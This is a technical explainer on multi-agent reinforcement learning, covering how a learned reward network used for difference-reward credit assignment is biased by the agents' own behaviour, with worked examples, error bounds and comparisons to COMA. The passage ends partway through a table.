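# Learned reward functions in multi-agent training: how agents' own behaviour biases them

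## Shared rewards and the problem of individual credit

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act in the same environment. After each step the environment returns a number, the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agents so that high rewards become more common. In *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) name routing network packets and coordinating autonomous vehicles as natural uses. Agents on a team usually all receive the same reward, so the reward does not show whose action earned it. Some training algorithms address this by adding a neural network that learns to predict the reward while the agents are still learning, and its accuracy depends on how the agents behave.

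### A team as a decision process

A common model for such a team is the multi-agent Markov decision process, which Boutilier, in *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes*, put forward as a general framework for planning and learning with several agents. It has these parts:

- A set of $N$ agents.
- A state $s$, the full description of the environment at one moment (where every robot stands, say, and which items remain).
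- An action $a^i$ for each agent $i$. The agents act at the same time, and their choices together make up the joint action $a = \langle a^1, \dots, a^N \rangle$. The shorthand $a^{-i}$ stands for everyone's actions except agent $i$'s.
- A transition function $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the probability that state $s'$ follows when the team plays $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that nothing before $s$ affects this probability.
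- A shared reward $R(s, a)$, one number per step that every agent receives.
- A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

A policy $\pi^i(a^i \mid s)$ gives the probability that agent $i$ picks action $a^i$ in state $s$. In deep reinforcement learning a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta^i$ computes these probabilities. Given the state, each agent draws its action independently of the others. The return is the discounted sum of rewards from step $t$ to the end of the episode,

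$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. Training aims to raise the average return.

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. In an example from *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024), each agent has six actions, so three agents have 216 joint actions and five have 7,776. Any function of the joint action, including one that predicts the reward, has to cover all of them.

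A deployed robot often has access only to its own sensor readings. Many algorithms therefore use centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, the algorithm may use the full state and every agent's actions, but each finished policy needs only its own agent's observations. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes such methods as the most common in the field. Training can include helper networks that use all of this information, because the agents don't need those networks afterwards.

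### Learning from the return

Policy gradient methods adjust the parameters $\theta^i$ directly, in the direction that raises the average return. The simplest of them is REINFORCE, which goes back to Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. The agents play a whole episode with their current policies, the algorithm computes the return from each step, and each agent then makes the update

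$$\theta^i \leftarrow \theta^i + \alpha \sum_t \gamma^t \, G_t \, \nabla_{\theta^i} \log \pi^i(a^i_t \mid s_t).$$

The gradient term points in the direction that makes the action just taken more likely. The return $G_t$ sets how far to move that way (backwards, if negative), and $\alpha$ is a small step size. The logarithm divides the gradient by the action's probability, so an action does not become more likely merely because the agent takes it often. Albrecht and colleagues stress that the formula holds only for data that the current policies produce, so episodes from older policies can't be used.

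The trouble with REINFORCE is noise. A return depends on every state and action in the rest of the episode, so two identical choices can lead to very different updates. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from the return. If $b$ takes the same value whichever action the agent picks, its average effect on the update is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a^i \sim \pi^i}\left[\, b \, \nabla \log \pi^i(a^i \mid s) \right] = b \sum_{a^i} \pi^i(a^i \mid s) \, \frac{\nabla \pi^i(a^i \mid s)}{\pi^i(a^i \mid s)}$$

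$$= b \, \nabla \sum_{a^i} \pi^i(a^i \mid s)$$

$$= b \, \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities cancel, leaving the gradient of their sum, which is zero because the sum is always 1. The baseline can depend on the state and on the teammates' actions $a^{-i}$, since the teammates choose without seeing agent $i$'s choice, but it cannot depend on $a^i$. This argument covers a single step. A baseline that includes later rewards needs more care, because the current action affects which states come later.

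### Three robots and one reward

Albrecht and colleagues illustrate the credit problem with a foraging game. Each robot and each item has a skill level, and a group of robots next to an item can pick it up if their levels add up to at least the item's. In their example, three robots try to collect items, and all three receive a reward of +1, although only two succeed, by working together, and the third is too weak to pick up anything.

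In a simplified version, each robot either collects or waits. The reward is 1 if robots 1 and 2 both collect and 0 otherwise, whatever robot 3 does. Robot 1 currently collects with probability 0.8, and robots 2 and 3 with probability 0.5. On one step, all three collect, and the reward is 1.

REINFORCE with the shared reward now makes collecting more likely for all three robots, including robot 3, which contributes nothing. This error averages out, because robot 3 is just as likely to be waiting when a reward arrives, and the update then makes waiting more likely. But robot 3's individual updates are pure noise. Suppose each policy has a single parameter, the log-odds of collecting. The gradient term is then $1-p$ after "collect" and $-p$ after "wait", where $p$ is the probability of collecting. A reward arrives on 40% of steps (0.8 × 0.5), and since $p = 0.5$ for robot 3, each reward moves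 its parameter up or down at random by half a step size.

A shared reward makes it harder to judge each agent's contribution as the team grows. Tumer and Wolpert point out in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that every additional agent affects the same team score and so dilutes the effect of each agent's own action on it. Moghaddasi (2026) notes in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* that the same reward follows a useful action, a redundant one and one with no effect. Multi-agent credit assignment is the problem of working out each agent's part in the result. It adds to the older, temporal problem of finding out which of an agent's past actions led to a reward.

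### Difference rewards and the aristocrat utility

One answer is to compare what happened with what would have happened had a single agent acted otherwise. The difference reward for agent $i$ is

$$D^i = R(s, a) - R(s, \langle a^{-i}, c^i \rangle),$$

where $c^i$ is a default action, such as doing nothing, and the teammates' actions stay as they were. An early relative appears in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* under the name "wonderful life utility", after the film: it resembles the change in the team's score if the agent "had never existed".

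A default action is not always easy to find. The aristocrat utility, which Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, derived as a payoff for members of large collectives, avoids the choice. In the form that policy gradient methods use, it subtracts the average reward over the agent's own policy:

$$U^i = R(s, a) - \sum_{c^i} \pi^i(c^i \mid s) \, R(s, \langle a^{-i}, c^i \rangle).$$

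The name loosely reflects the comparison of an agent's actual action with the average one. For the step on which all three robots collect, with waiting as the default action, the two formulas give:

| Robot | Shared reward | Reward had it waited | Difference reward | Average reward over its policy | Aristocrat utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
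| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The difference reward and the aristocrat utility are both zero for robot 3. Robots 1 and 2 were each indispensable, so each gets a difference reward of 1. These add up to 2 although the team earned only 1, so difference rewards are not shares of the team's reward. Robot 1's aristocrat utility is only 0.2 because it collects most of the time anyway. Had it waited, the team would have earned 0 and its utility would have been 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. The gap between collecting and waiting is therefore 1, as it is under the difference reward.

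The term subtracted from the team's reward to give an agent's difference reward does not depend on that agent's own choice. Any change of action that raises the agent's difference reward therefore raises the team's reward by the same amount. *Local Approximation of Difference Evaluation Functions* (Colby, Duchow-Pressley and colleagues, 2016) calls this property factoredness. For the same reason, the subtracted term is a valid baseline for a single step, so the agent's one-step update is on average the same as with the shared reward.

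When the aristocrat utility replaces the shared reward, robot 3's updates disappear, as one would hope, but robot 1's become noisier. The variance of robot 1's one-step update rises from 0.0096 to 0.0352 squared step sizes. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* that a baseline reduces the noise if it is closer than zero is to a certain ideal value. For robot 1, when robot 2 collects, the ideal value is 0.2, but the aristocrat utility subtracts 0.8, which is farther from 0.2 than zero is. These methods tend to reduce noise, but they can increase it for a particular agent.

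Both measures can also give an agent no credit for a useful action. If robot 2 waits, the reward is 0 whatever robot 1 does, so robot 1 gets no credit for collecting, even though the team will need it to collect. For such tasks, Moghaddasi describes a variant called D++, which adds imaginary copies of the agent and measures how the team's score changes.

Experiments suggest that individual credit often helps agents learn. In one by Tumer and Wolpert, each of 100 agents controlled a faulty measuring device and decided whether to include it in a subset. The goal was to bring the subset's average distortion close to zero. Agents that learned from the team's score struggled to learn anything within 200 steps, while those that used the aristocrat utility did better than agents trained with any other method tested.

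The gains look less even in a recent application to language models. Li and colleagues trained pairs of agents in which a "Thinker" writes out reasoning for a mathematics problem and a "Solver" gives the final answer. They also had the Solver answer alone, and credited the Thinker with the difference between the two results. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, this method beat the shared reward for all four models in the main comparison, by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. On a smaller set, AMC23, three models gained 10 to 15 points and the fourth lost 12.5. The comparison does not hold the amount of computation equal, since the Solver's extra answers need extra checking.

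### Rewards for actions nobody took

Computing robot 2's credit requires knowing what the team would have earned had robot 2 waited, but that reward was not observed because robot 2 did not wait. In general, the aristocrat utility requires one unobserved reward for each action that each agent did not take. That is three per step for the three robots, and it would be 152 in Moghaddasi's wildfire simulation, where eight agents each choose among 20 actions.

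There are three ways to get such what-if rewards:

- **A known formula.** If the designer has written the reward down as a function of state and joint action, a program can evaluate it for any joint action at no risk.
- **Simulator replay.** The program restores a simulator to the saved moment and runs it again with one action changed. Kagan Tumer and Adrian Agogino did this for air traffic, at the price of an extra run for each agent.
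- **A learned function.** A model fits the rewards seen so far and predicts the missing ones. Colby and colleagues had each agent estimate the team's score from its own state and action alone, and reached up to 98% of the performance of exactly computed difference rewards.

A learned function is the only one of the three options available when the reward formula is unknown and the environment cannot be rewound. This situation is common, which is why researchers train a reward network, $R_\psi$, to predict the reward from the state and the joint action.

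A learned reward function can either supplement the true reward or replace it. In Dr.ReinforceR, a policy gradient algorithm for teams, the environment supplies the true reward for what the agents did, and a learned network only estimates the what-if rewards that the algorithm subtracts from it. Errors in these estimates distort the credit each agent gets, but the team's result is still measured correctly. In preference learning, people compare examples of behaviour and a model turns their judgements into scores. These scores replace the true reward, which cannot be observed, so errors in them change what counts as a good result.

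In both jobs, the agents' behaviour largely determines which examples the network learns from, but training also requires its predictions for actions the agents rarely or never take. Errors in those predictions can enter the policy updates and change the agents' behaviour, which then produces the data for the next round of fitting.

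## Training a reward network alongside the agents

*Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (Castellini, Devlin and colleagues, 2020) introduced two variants of REINFORCE in which each agent learns from its aristocrat utility. Dr.Reinforce (short for "difference rewards REINFORCE") computes the what-if rewards from a known formula. Dr.ReinforceR replaces the formula with one reward network for the whole team, which it fits while the agents are still learning.

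### One round of training

A round begins with the agents playing an episode under their current policies. At each step $t$ the algorithm records the state $s_t$, the joint action $a_t$ and the reward $r_t$. It fits the network to these records by lowering the squared error

$$\mathcal{L}_t(\psi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(r_t - R_\psi(s_t, a_t)\right)^2.$$

One gradient step on this loss changes the network's parameters $\psi$ in proportion to the residual:

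$$\psi \leftarrow \psi + \alpha_\psi \left(r_t - R_\psi(s_t, a_t)\right) \nabla_\psi R_\psi(s_t, a_t),$$

where $\alpha_\psi$ is the network's learning rate, or step size. If the same state and joint action can yield different rewards, the best prediction under squared error is their average.

Next come the what-if rewards. For each agent $i$, the algorithm queries the network once for every action $c^i$ open to that agent, leaving the teammates' actions as they were. These predictions take the place of the true rewards in the average that the aristocrat utility subtracts:

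$$\hat{U}^i_t = r_t - \sum_{c^i} \pi^i(c^i \mid s_t) \, R_\psi(s_t, \langle a_t^{-i}, c^i \rangle).$$

The hat marks an estimate. The discounted sum of these values from step $t$ to the end of the episode is the difference return,

$$\hat{G}^i_t = \hat{U}^i_t + \gamma \hat{U}^i_{t+1} + \gamma^2 \hat{U}^i_{t+2} + \dots,$$

which takes the place of the ordinary return $G_t$ in the REINFORCE update.

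Castellini and colleagues call the subtracted sum an unbiased baseline, but whether it is unbiased depends on how actions affect later states. The agents play the next episode with their new policies.

In the earlier example with three robots, the reward is 1 on the step when all of them collect. Early in training, the network might predict 0.9 for this joint action. It might also predict 0.3 if only robot 1 waits, 0.2 if only robot 2 waits and 0.6 if only robot 3 waits. The true rewards for those three joint actions are 0, 0 and 1.

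| Robot | Prediction if it collects | Prediction if it waits | Average over its policy | Estimated aristocrat utility | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |

Robot 3 gets a credit of 0.25 despite contributing nothing, mainly because the network predicts too low a reward for the case in which it waits. The fitting step compares only the 0.9 prediction with the observed reward of 1, so the other three predictions, including the one for Robot 3 waiting, change only because they depend on the same parameters.

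### Recorded pairs and queried pairs

With $N$ agents and $k$ actions each, one step takes $Nk$ queries. Each agent's $k$ options include the action it took, so $N$ queries are for the joint action that the team played and the other $N(k-1)$ are for joint actions it did not play. In the two tasks on which Castellini and colleagues tested the algorithm, each agent can move in four directions or stand still. Three agents therefore need 15 queries per step, 12 of them for unplayed joint actions, and eight agents need 40, 32 of them for unplayed ones. The number of queries grows only linearly with the number of agents because the teammates' actions stay fixed, whereas the full set of joint actions grows from 125 with three agents to 390,625 with eight.

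The two kinds of pair are these:

- The training data hold pairs $(s_t, a_t)$: states that the agents reach, with the joint actions that they choose there. In a state $s$, the joint action $a$ turns up with probability $\prod_j \pi^j(a^j \mid s)$.
- The queries concern pairs $(s_t, \langle a_t^{-i}, c^i \rangle)$, one for each agent $i$ and each action $c^i$. The state and the teammates' actions come from the same play, but agent $i$'s action runs through all $k$ options, however rarely its policy picks them.

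So a query differs from a recorded pair in at most one agent's action. The average also weights each prediction by the action's probability, which reduces the effect of errors on actions the agent now rarely takes. The network must still infer the reward for an unplayed pair from other data. Moghaddasi describes the same situation for a network that predicts returns in the wildfire simulation. At any moment, that network receives no outcome for an agent's 19 untaken actions. It can learn about them only from other moments when agents chose them and through its shared weights.

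### COMA's critic

Foerster and colleagues considered learned reward functions when they designed COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), but decided against them for two reasons. Earlier estimates of difference rewards still required someone to choose a default action, and a learned reward function would add a second source of approximation error to a method that already trains a critic. Dr.ReinforceR avoids both problems because the aristocrat utility uses no default action and REINFORCE has no critic.

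COMA instead trains a central critic, $Q(s, a)$, which predicts the return after the team plays $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its current policies. Each agent's credit is its counterfactual advantage,

$$A^i = Q(s, a) - \sum_{c^i} \pi^i(c^i \mid s) \, Q(s, \langle a^{-i}, c^i \rangle).$$

In COMA, each agent's policy uses its own observations, but the formula uses $s$ for simplicity. The formula is the aristocrat utility with predicted returns in place of rewards. Both of its terms are predictions, whereas in Dr.ReinforceR the first term is the observed reward.

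Querying the critic takes little compute. It takes the state and the teammates' actions and has one output for each of agent $i$'s $k$ actions, so one pass through the network gives all $k$ values. A network with an output for every joint action would need $k^N$ outputs.

Training the critic is harder, because the return from a step includes rewards that have not yet arrived. The simplest target for a critic is

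$$y_t = r_t + \gamma \, \bar{Q}(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1}),$$

where $\bar{Q}$ is an older copy of the critic itself. Using a network's own estimates in its targets is called bootstrapping. Foerster and colleagues mix targets of this kind that look one, two or more steps ahead, and they refresh the copy every 150 training steps. Between refreshes the copy holds still, but each refresh changes the targets.

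### A private network for each agent

Colby and colleagues worked with much less information. Each agent fits a private function of its own local state $s^i$ and action to the team's score, the only signal that all agents receive. Its estimated difference reward is

$$\hat{D}^i = r_t - R_{\psi^i}(s^i_t, c^i).$$

This takes only one query per agent. In one test, a congestion problem, 1,000 agents each choose one of ten nights to visit a bar. There are $10^{1000}$ joint actions, but each agent needs to store only ten numbers, one per night.

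The drawback is that the function cannot distinguish between situations in which the teammates act differently, so an agent's credit still depends on its teammates' choices. Robot 3's private function, for example, would learn that the team earns 0.4 on average when robot 3 waits, because robots 1 and 2 both collect on 40% of steps. Robot 3's estimated difference reward is therefore 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 when all three robots collect, although the exact value is 0, and −0.4 when a teammate waits.

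Colby and colleagues expect these estimates to be very noisy at first and to improve as the teammates' policies settle. This fits the example, where robot 3's estimate would be exactly 0 if robots 1 and 2 always collected. In their simulation of rovers that observe points of interest, agents with private functions reached 88% of the performance of exact difference rewards with 10 rovers and 79% with 100. They attribute the larger team's slower learning to poor approximations early in training.

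### Fixed and moving targets

Whether a target moves depends on which actions are missing from the network's input. The critic's input leaves out everything that the team will do later, so its target is an average over future behaviour. The private function's input leaves out what the teammates are doing now, so its target is an average over their current behaviour:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a^{-i} \sim \pi^{-i}}\left[ R(s, \langle a^{-i}, a^i \rangle) \right].$$

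When the policies change, both averages change. The central reward network receives the full state and every action that affects the reward, so it has no behaviour left to average over. As long as the environment's reward function doesn't change, the correct output for a given state and set of actions stays the same throughout training.

Suppose that the robots face the same choice twice in an episode, with $\gamma = 0.9$, and that robot 2 learns to collect with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. The other two policies stay as they were. The correct targets on the first step are then:

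| Learned function and what it predicts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reward network: reward when all three collect | 1 | 1 |
| COMA's critic: return when all three collect | 1.36 | 1.65 |
| Robot 1's private function: average reward when it collects | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The critic's target rises because the second step has become more likely to succeed (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 instead of 0.4). It would rise even if the critic's estimates were perfect. Bootstrapping also makes the targets shift whenever the critic's own estimates change.

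Old records therefore stay correct for the reward network, and fitting it is an ordinary regression problem. Castellini and colleagues give this as their main reason for learning the reward rather than the return, although both functions have the same number of inputs to cover.

### Which learns first

Castellini and colleagues warn that the reward network has to converge before the policies get stuck in a local optimum (a set of policies that no small change improves), because accurate credit may come too late to move them out of it. They describe no initial phase in which the network trains alone, so whether it converges in time depends largely on the training settings.

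Their reward network has one hidden layer of 256 units, as do the critics in their comparison. They chose the learning rates by a grid search, separately for each task. In the multi-rover task, agents spread out to cover landmarks, and the reward depends on the distance from each landmark to the nearest agent, with a penalty for collisions. In the predator–prey task, the team earns a bonus while a randomly moving prey is within one cell of a predator, and nothing otherwise. The search gave these rates, including those for their policy gradient version of Colby and colleagues' method:

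| Method | Task | Policy's rate | Learned function's rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr.ReinforceR | Multi-rover | 0.0005 | 0.025 | 50 |
| Dr.ReinforceR | Predator–prey | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 0.2 |
| COMA | Multi-rover | 0.00005 | 0.0005 | 10 |
| COMA | Predator–prey | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 50 |
| Colby and colleagues | Multi-rover | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 1 |
| Colby and colleagues | Predator–prey | 0.0005 | 0.00005 | 0.1 |

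COMA's critic deliberately has a higher learning rate than its policies in both tasks, because critics should learn faster than the policies that depend on them. The convergence proof that Foerster and colleagues use also requires the policies to change more slowly than the critic. For Dr.ReinforceR, the rates suggest that the reward network learns first in the multi-rover task. In predator–prey, they suggest that the policies learn first, so the policies may start to settle on particular behaviours while the reward network's predictions are still poor.

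This is only weak evidence about the actual order. A learning rate multiplies a gradient, and the two gradients have different scales because the reward network's depends on the error in a single reward, while the policy's depends on a sum over the rest of the episode. The number of updates also matters. In their experiments, Foerster and colleagues used the same learning rate, 0.0005, for the critic and the policies, but updated the critic for every time step and the policies once per batch. The reward network may also have less to learn at the start in predator–prey. Three predators have at most 27 of the grid's 100 cells within range, so the reward is zero for most random placements, and a network that always predicts something near zero is already right most of the time.

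A more serious worry is that Castellini and colleagues tuned the rates with only three agents and reused them for larger teams. In a short conference version, also called *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2021) plot about 500,000 training episodes for three agents and 1.4 million for eight. Eight agents therefore get almost three times as much training but have 3,125 times as many joint actions. The network can work at that scale only if what it learns from some joint actions carries over to others.

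### Why a fixed target is not enough

A fixed target settles the right answer for each pair, but the agents still determine which pairs reach the network. Over many steps, the fitting procedure minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \pi}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\left(R(s, a) - R_\psi(s, a)\right)^2\right],$$

an average over the agents' own behaviour. An error on a common pair counts heavily, an error on a rare pair hardly at all, and an error on a pair that never occurs not at all. Two networks can therefore have the same loss and give quite different answers to the same query. Castellini and colleagues recognise this themselves: they note that the agents' behaviour can bias the learned function even though its target does not move. They restart every episode from random positions, which varies the states, but the joint actions still come from the policies.

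Uneven data can also shift predictions for pairs that do occur, if the model is too simple to fit all of them at once. For example, *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for teams whose agents act in turn. The method models the team's reward as a sum of contributions, one per agent, and refits it on each batch of data, so the result is the best such sum for the policies that collected that batch.

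No such sum can exactly match the reward for robots 1 and 2, which is 1 only if both collect. With collecting probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the least-squares fit predicts −0.4 when both wait, where the true reward is 0. If robot 2's probability rises to 0.9, that prediction falls to −0.72. The true reward function has not changed, but both robots now wait in 2% of the data instead of 10%, so the fit trades accuracy there for accuracy elsewhere. Deshmukh and colleagues can add terms for pairs of agents, and one such term would remove the error in this example.

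A neural network is far more flexible than a sum of separate contributions, but this one has 256 hidden units whether the team has three agents or eight. With eight, fitting it may involve the same kind of trade-off.

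## How the agents' behaviour skews the data and the predictions

Trained agents mostly repeat the actions that have worked well so far, so the training data contain a few joint actions many times and most others rarely or never. The harm this can do depends on which pairs the algorithm queries and how much weight it gives the answers.

### Coverage ratios

Let $d(s,a)$ be the share of the training data that the pair $(s,a)$ makes up, and $q(s,a)$ its share of the queries. The pair's coverage ratio is $q(s,a)/d(s,a)$. At a ratio of 40, the pair is 40 times as common among the queries as in the data. The worst ratio is

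$$C = \max_{s,a} \frac{q(s,a)}{d(s,a)}.$$

Suppose each agent has five actions and takes its favourite with probability 0.9 and each of the other four with probability 0.025. Suppose also that the queries concern the same states as the data, so only the actions matter.

Under a uniform query, each agent takes each action with probability 0.2. The data covers joint actions worst when every agent takes a rare action. With $N$ agents, each of these joint actions has probability $0.2^N$ among the queries and $0.025^N$ in the data, so it is $8^N$ times as likely in the queries as in the data.

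A difference reward with a default action changes only one agent's action. The teammates' actions come from their policies in both the queries and the data, so their probabilities cancel. Every query contains the default action. If the agent plays that action on only 2.5% of steps, the ratio of its probability in the queries to its probability in the data is $1/0.025 = 40$ for a team of any size. If the default is the action the agent plays most often, the ratio is only about 1.1.

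For the aristocrat utility, the algorithm queries each of the agent's five actions once and weights each prediction by the action's probability. The weighted queries therefore follow the agent's policy exactly as the recorded actions do, so every pair has a ratio of 1. Without the weights, a rare action would have a ratio of $0.2/0.025 = 8$.

| Queries | Worst ratio | Three agents | Eight agents |
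|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over joint actions | $8^N$ | 512 | 16,777,216 |
| One agent switches to a rare default action | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Aristocrat utility, weighted by the policy | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The ratio of 1 assumes that the data come from the current policies. If an agent's favourite action has changed since the team collected the data, the new favourite's probability may have risen from 0.025 to 0.9, which gives a ratio of 36. If three agents have all changed favourites in this way, the worst ratio is $36^3 = 46{,}656$. Policies that change in small steps don't produce such a large ratio at once, because the team collects new data as they change. But a reward network that learns more slowly than the policies can still lag behind, and its predictions then reflect what the agents used to do.

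### From coverage to error

The coverage ratio limits how much larger the error on the queries can be than the error on the data. Write $e(s,a)$ for the residual $R(s,a) - R_\psi(s,a)$. Multiplying and dividing by $d$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[e^2\right] = \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,\frac{q(s,a)}{d(s,a)}\,e(s,a)^2 \;\le\; C \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\,e(s,a)^2 = C\;\mathbb{E}_d\left[e^2\right].$$

The off-policy error is at most the coverage ratio times the on-policy error. The ratio is defined only if every queried pair has some chance of appearing in the data. The off-policy error reaches this limit when all of the error falls on pairs with the highest ratio.

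If a reward lies between 0 and 1 and a network's mean squared error on the data is 0.0001, its typical (root mean square) error is 0.01. The typical error is also 0.01 for the aristocrat utility's weighted queries, but it can be as high as 0.063 for a rare default action and 0.23 for uniform queries with three agents. With eight agents, the bound for uniform queries is 41, which is useless for a reward that never exceeds 1. The bounds are worst cases, and a network that generalises well may be just as accurate on rare pairs as on common ones, but good accuracy on the agents' own play can't establish that the network generalises this well.

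The aristocrat utility gets a further guarantee. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the error in the subtracted term satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{c^i} \pi^i(c^i \mid s)\, e(s, \langle a^{-i}, c^i\rangle)\Big)^2\Big] \le \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{c^i} \pi^i(c^i \mid s)\, e(s, \langle a^{-i}, c^i\rangle)^2\Big] = \mathbb{E}_d\left[e^2\right].$$

The individual predictions inside that term lack this protection. For an action with probability 0.025, the mean squared error can be 40 times the on-policy value, which makes the root mean square error about 6.3 times as large. But the prediction is weighted by 0.025, so its error contributes at most 0.16 times the typical on-policy error to the subtracted term.

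The risky queries are therefore those that give full weight to the prediction for a rare action or change several agents' actions at once. Doing nothing is a natural default action for a difference reward, but busy agents may almost never do it. The average in Dr.ReinforceR is much safer, provided that the network is accurate on the agents' current behaviour.

Research on learning from fixed data sets also distinguishes changes by one agent from changes by many. In *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*, Cui and Du (2022) studied games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. They found that learning an equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy alone, requires data that cover not only the equilibrium strategies but also what happens when a single player deviates. This is far less than covering everything. According to *Fast Rates in α-Potential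 Games via Regularized Mirror Descent* (2026), the requirement grows with the sum of the agents' action counts, not their product. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has a similar result for preference data.

*Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (2026) points out that Cui and Du's condition is circular in practice, because checking it requires knowing the equilibrium being sought. *Fast Rates* avoids this by measuring coverage from a known policy, such as the one that produced the data. The ratio of 40 for a default action is a measure of this kind, since it starts from the agents' current behaviour.

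Even when the data include one agent's deviations, a learned model can still predict their payoffs badly if they are very rare. In *Rank Without an Oracle*, Wang, Cao and Tang (2026) consider models that predict payoffs from logs of past play. Suppose that two agents each take action 1 independently with probability $p$, and that the model misses an effect of size $c$ that occurs only when both do. The omission adds $c^2p^2$ to the mean squared error on the log. If one agent then switches to action 1 for good, the omission adds $c^2p$ to the error on the new play, which is $1/p$ times as much.

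At $p = 0$ the log is of no use. In another example, player 1 never takes action 1, and two different games fit the log equally well. Taking that action would give player 1 an average payoff of 0.50 in one game and 0.55 in the other. No test that uses only the log is guaranteed to tell the two games apart more reliably than a coin toss.

### What the data leave open

Neural policies usually give every action at least a small probability, but a finite data set still misses some joint actions. Moghaddasi notes that a joint action with probability $p$ is missing after $n$ visits to the same state with probability $(1-p)^n$. Under the policies above, the joint action in which one agent takes a particular rare action and all its teammates take their most likely actions has a 13% chance of being missing after 100 visits with three agents, and a 30% chance with eight. With three agents, the chance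 rises to 95% if two of them have to take particular rare actions.

Exact states may recur far fewer than 100 times. Three predators and one prey can be arranged on a 10 × 10 grid in up to 100 million ways, and eight predators and one prey in up to $10^{18}$. Many queries therefore concern pairs with no record.

A short proposition by Moghaddasi shows that a good fit doesn't settle the answers to these queries. It concerns critics, but the same argument applies to a reward network. Take any fitted function and a pair that the team never played, in which agent $i$ takes action $b$. Add an arbitrary number $\lambda$ to the prediction for that pair and leave all the other predictions alone. The error on the data stays exactly the same, because no record contains the pair. But the agent's estimated aristocrat utility changes by

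$$-\pi^i(b \mid s)\,\lambda.$$

In the earlier example with three robots, the network predicted 0.6 for the case in which only robot 3 waits, and robot 3 got a credit of 0.25 although it contributed nothing. If the team has never played that joint action, a network that predicts the correct value of 1 fits the data no better, but it would cut robot 3's credit to 0.05, since $\lambda = 0.4$ and robot 3 waits with probability 0.5.

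Moghaddasi's proof assumes a function that can take any value at any pair. A real network is more constrained because its predictions share parameters, and regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, restricts it further. These constraints lead the network to a particular prediction for a pair, but that prediction comes from the network's design and initial weights, not from rewards observed for that pair.

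A small game shows how. Two agents each choose A or B. If both choose A, the reward is 10; if both choose B, it is 6; and if they choose differently, it is 0. Suppose that the data contain every outcome except AA. Three models can then fit the data perfectly:

- A table with a separate entry for each joint action never changes its entry for AA. If the entry starts at 0, the prediction stays at 0.
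- A model with one value for matching actions and another for different ones predicts 6 for AA, because BB is the only match in the data.
- Let $x_i$ be 1 if agent $i$ chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. The model $w_0 + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_{12}x_1x_2$ reaches $w_0 = 6$ and $w_1 = w_2 = -6$. The product $x_1x_2$ is 0 in every record, so the gradient for $w_{12}$ is always 0 and this weight never moves. The prediction for AA is $-6$ plus whatever value $w_{12}$ started with.

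The table would predict AA correctly only if its entry happened to start at 10, and the model with the product term only if $w_{12}$ started at 16. The model that only distinguishes matches from mismatches can't predict both AA and BB correctly. Large networks can also show traces of their starting point. The critics in Moghaddasi's wildfire simulation ranked the 20 actions almost identically for every type of agent, both before and after training.

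### A better fit and a worse forecast

The errors can be just as large when AA does occur in the data but is rare. Let each agent independently play A with probability $p$, and fit a model that adds one term per agent, $f_1(a^1) + f_2(a^2)$. Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, derived the least-squares fit of such a sum. Their formula requires the agents to act independently and every joint action to have some probability. For two agents it becomes

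$$f(a^1, a^2) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid a^1] + \mathbb{E}[R \mid a^2] - \mathbb{E}[R].$$

In this game, the average reward is $10p$ when a given agent plays A and $6(1-p)$ when it plays B. The overall average is $10p^2 + 6(1-p)^2$. For $p = 0.2$ these are 2, 4.8 and 4.24, so the prediction for AA is $2 + 2 - 4.24 = -0.24$. In general the residuals are

- $16(1-p)^2$ for AA,
- $-16p(1-p)$ for either mismatch,
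- $16p^2$ for BB.

The number 16 is $10 + 6 - 0 - 0$, which measures how far the reward is from being a sum of separate contributions. Weighting the squared residuals by how often each outcome occurs gives the mean squared on-policy error:

$$256\,p^2(1-p)^2\left[(1-p)^2 + 2p(1-p) + p^2\right] = 256\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

The last column of the table gives the error when all four joint actions count equally.

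| $p$ | Prediction for AA (true: 10) | Prediction for a mismatch (true: 0) | Prediction for BB (true: 6) | On-policy error | Uniform error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 16 | 16 |
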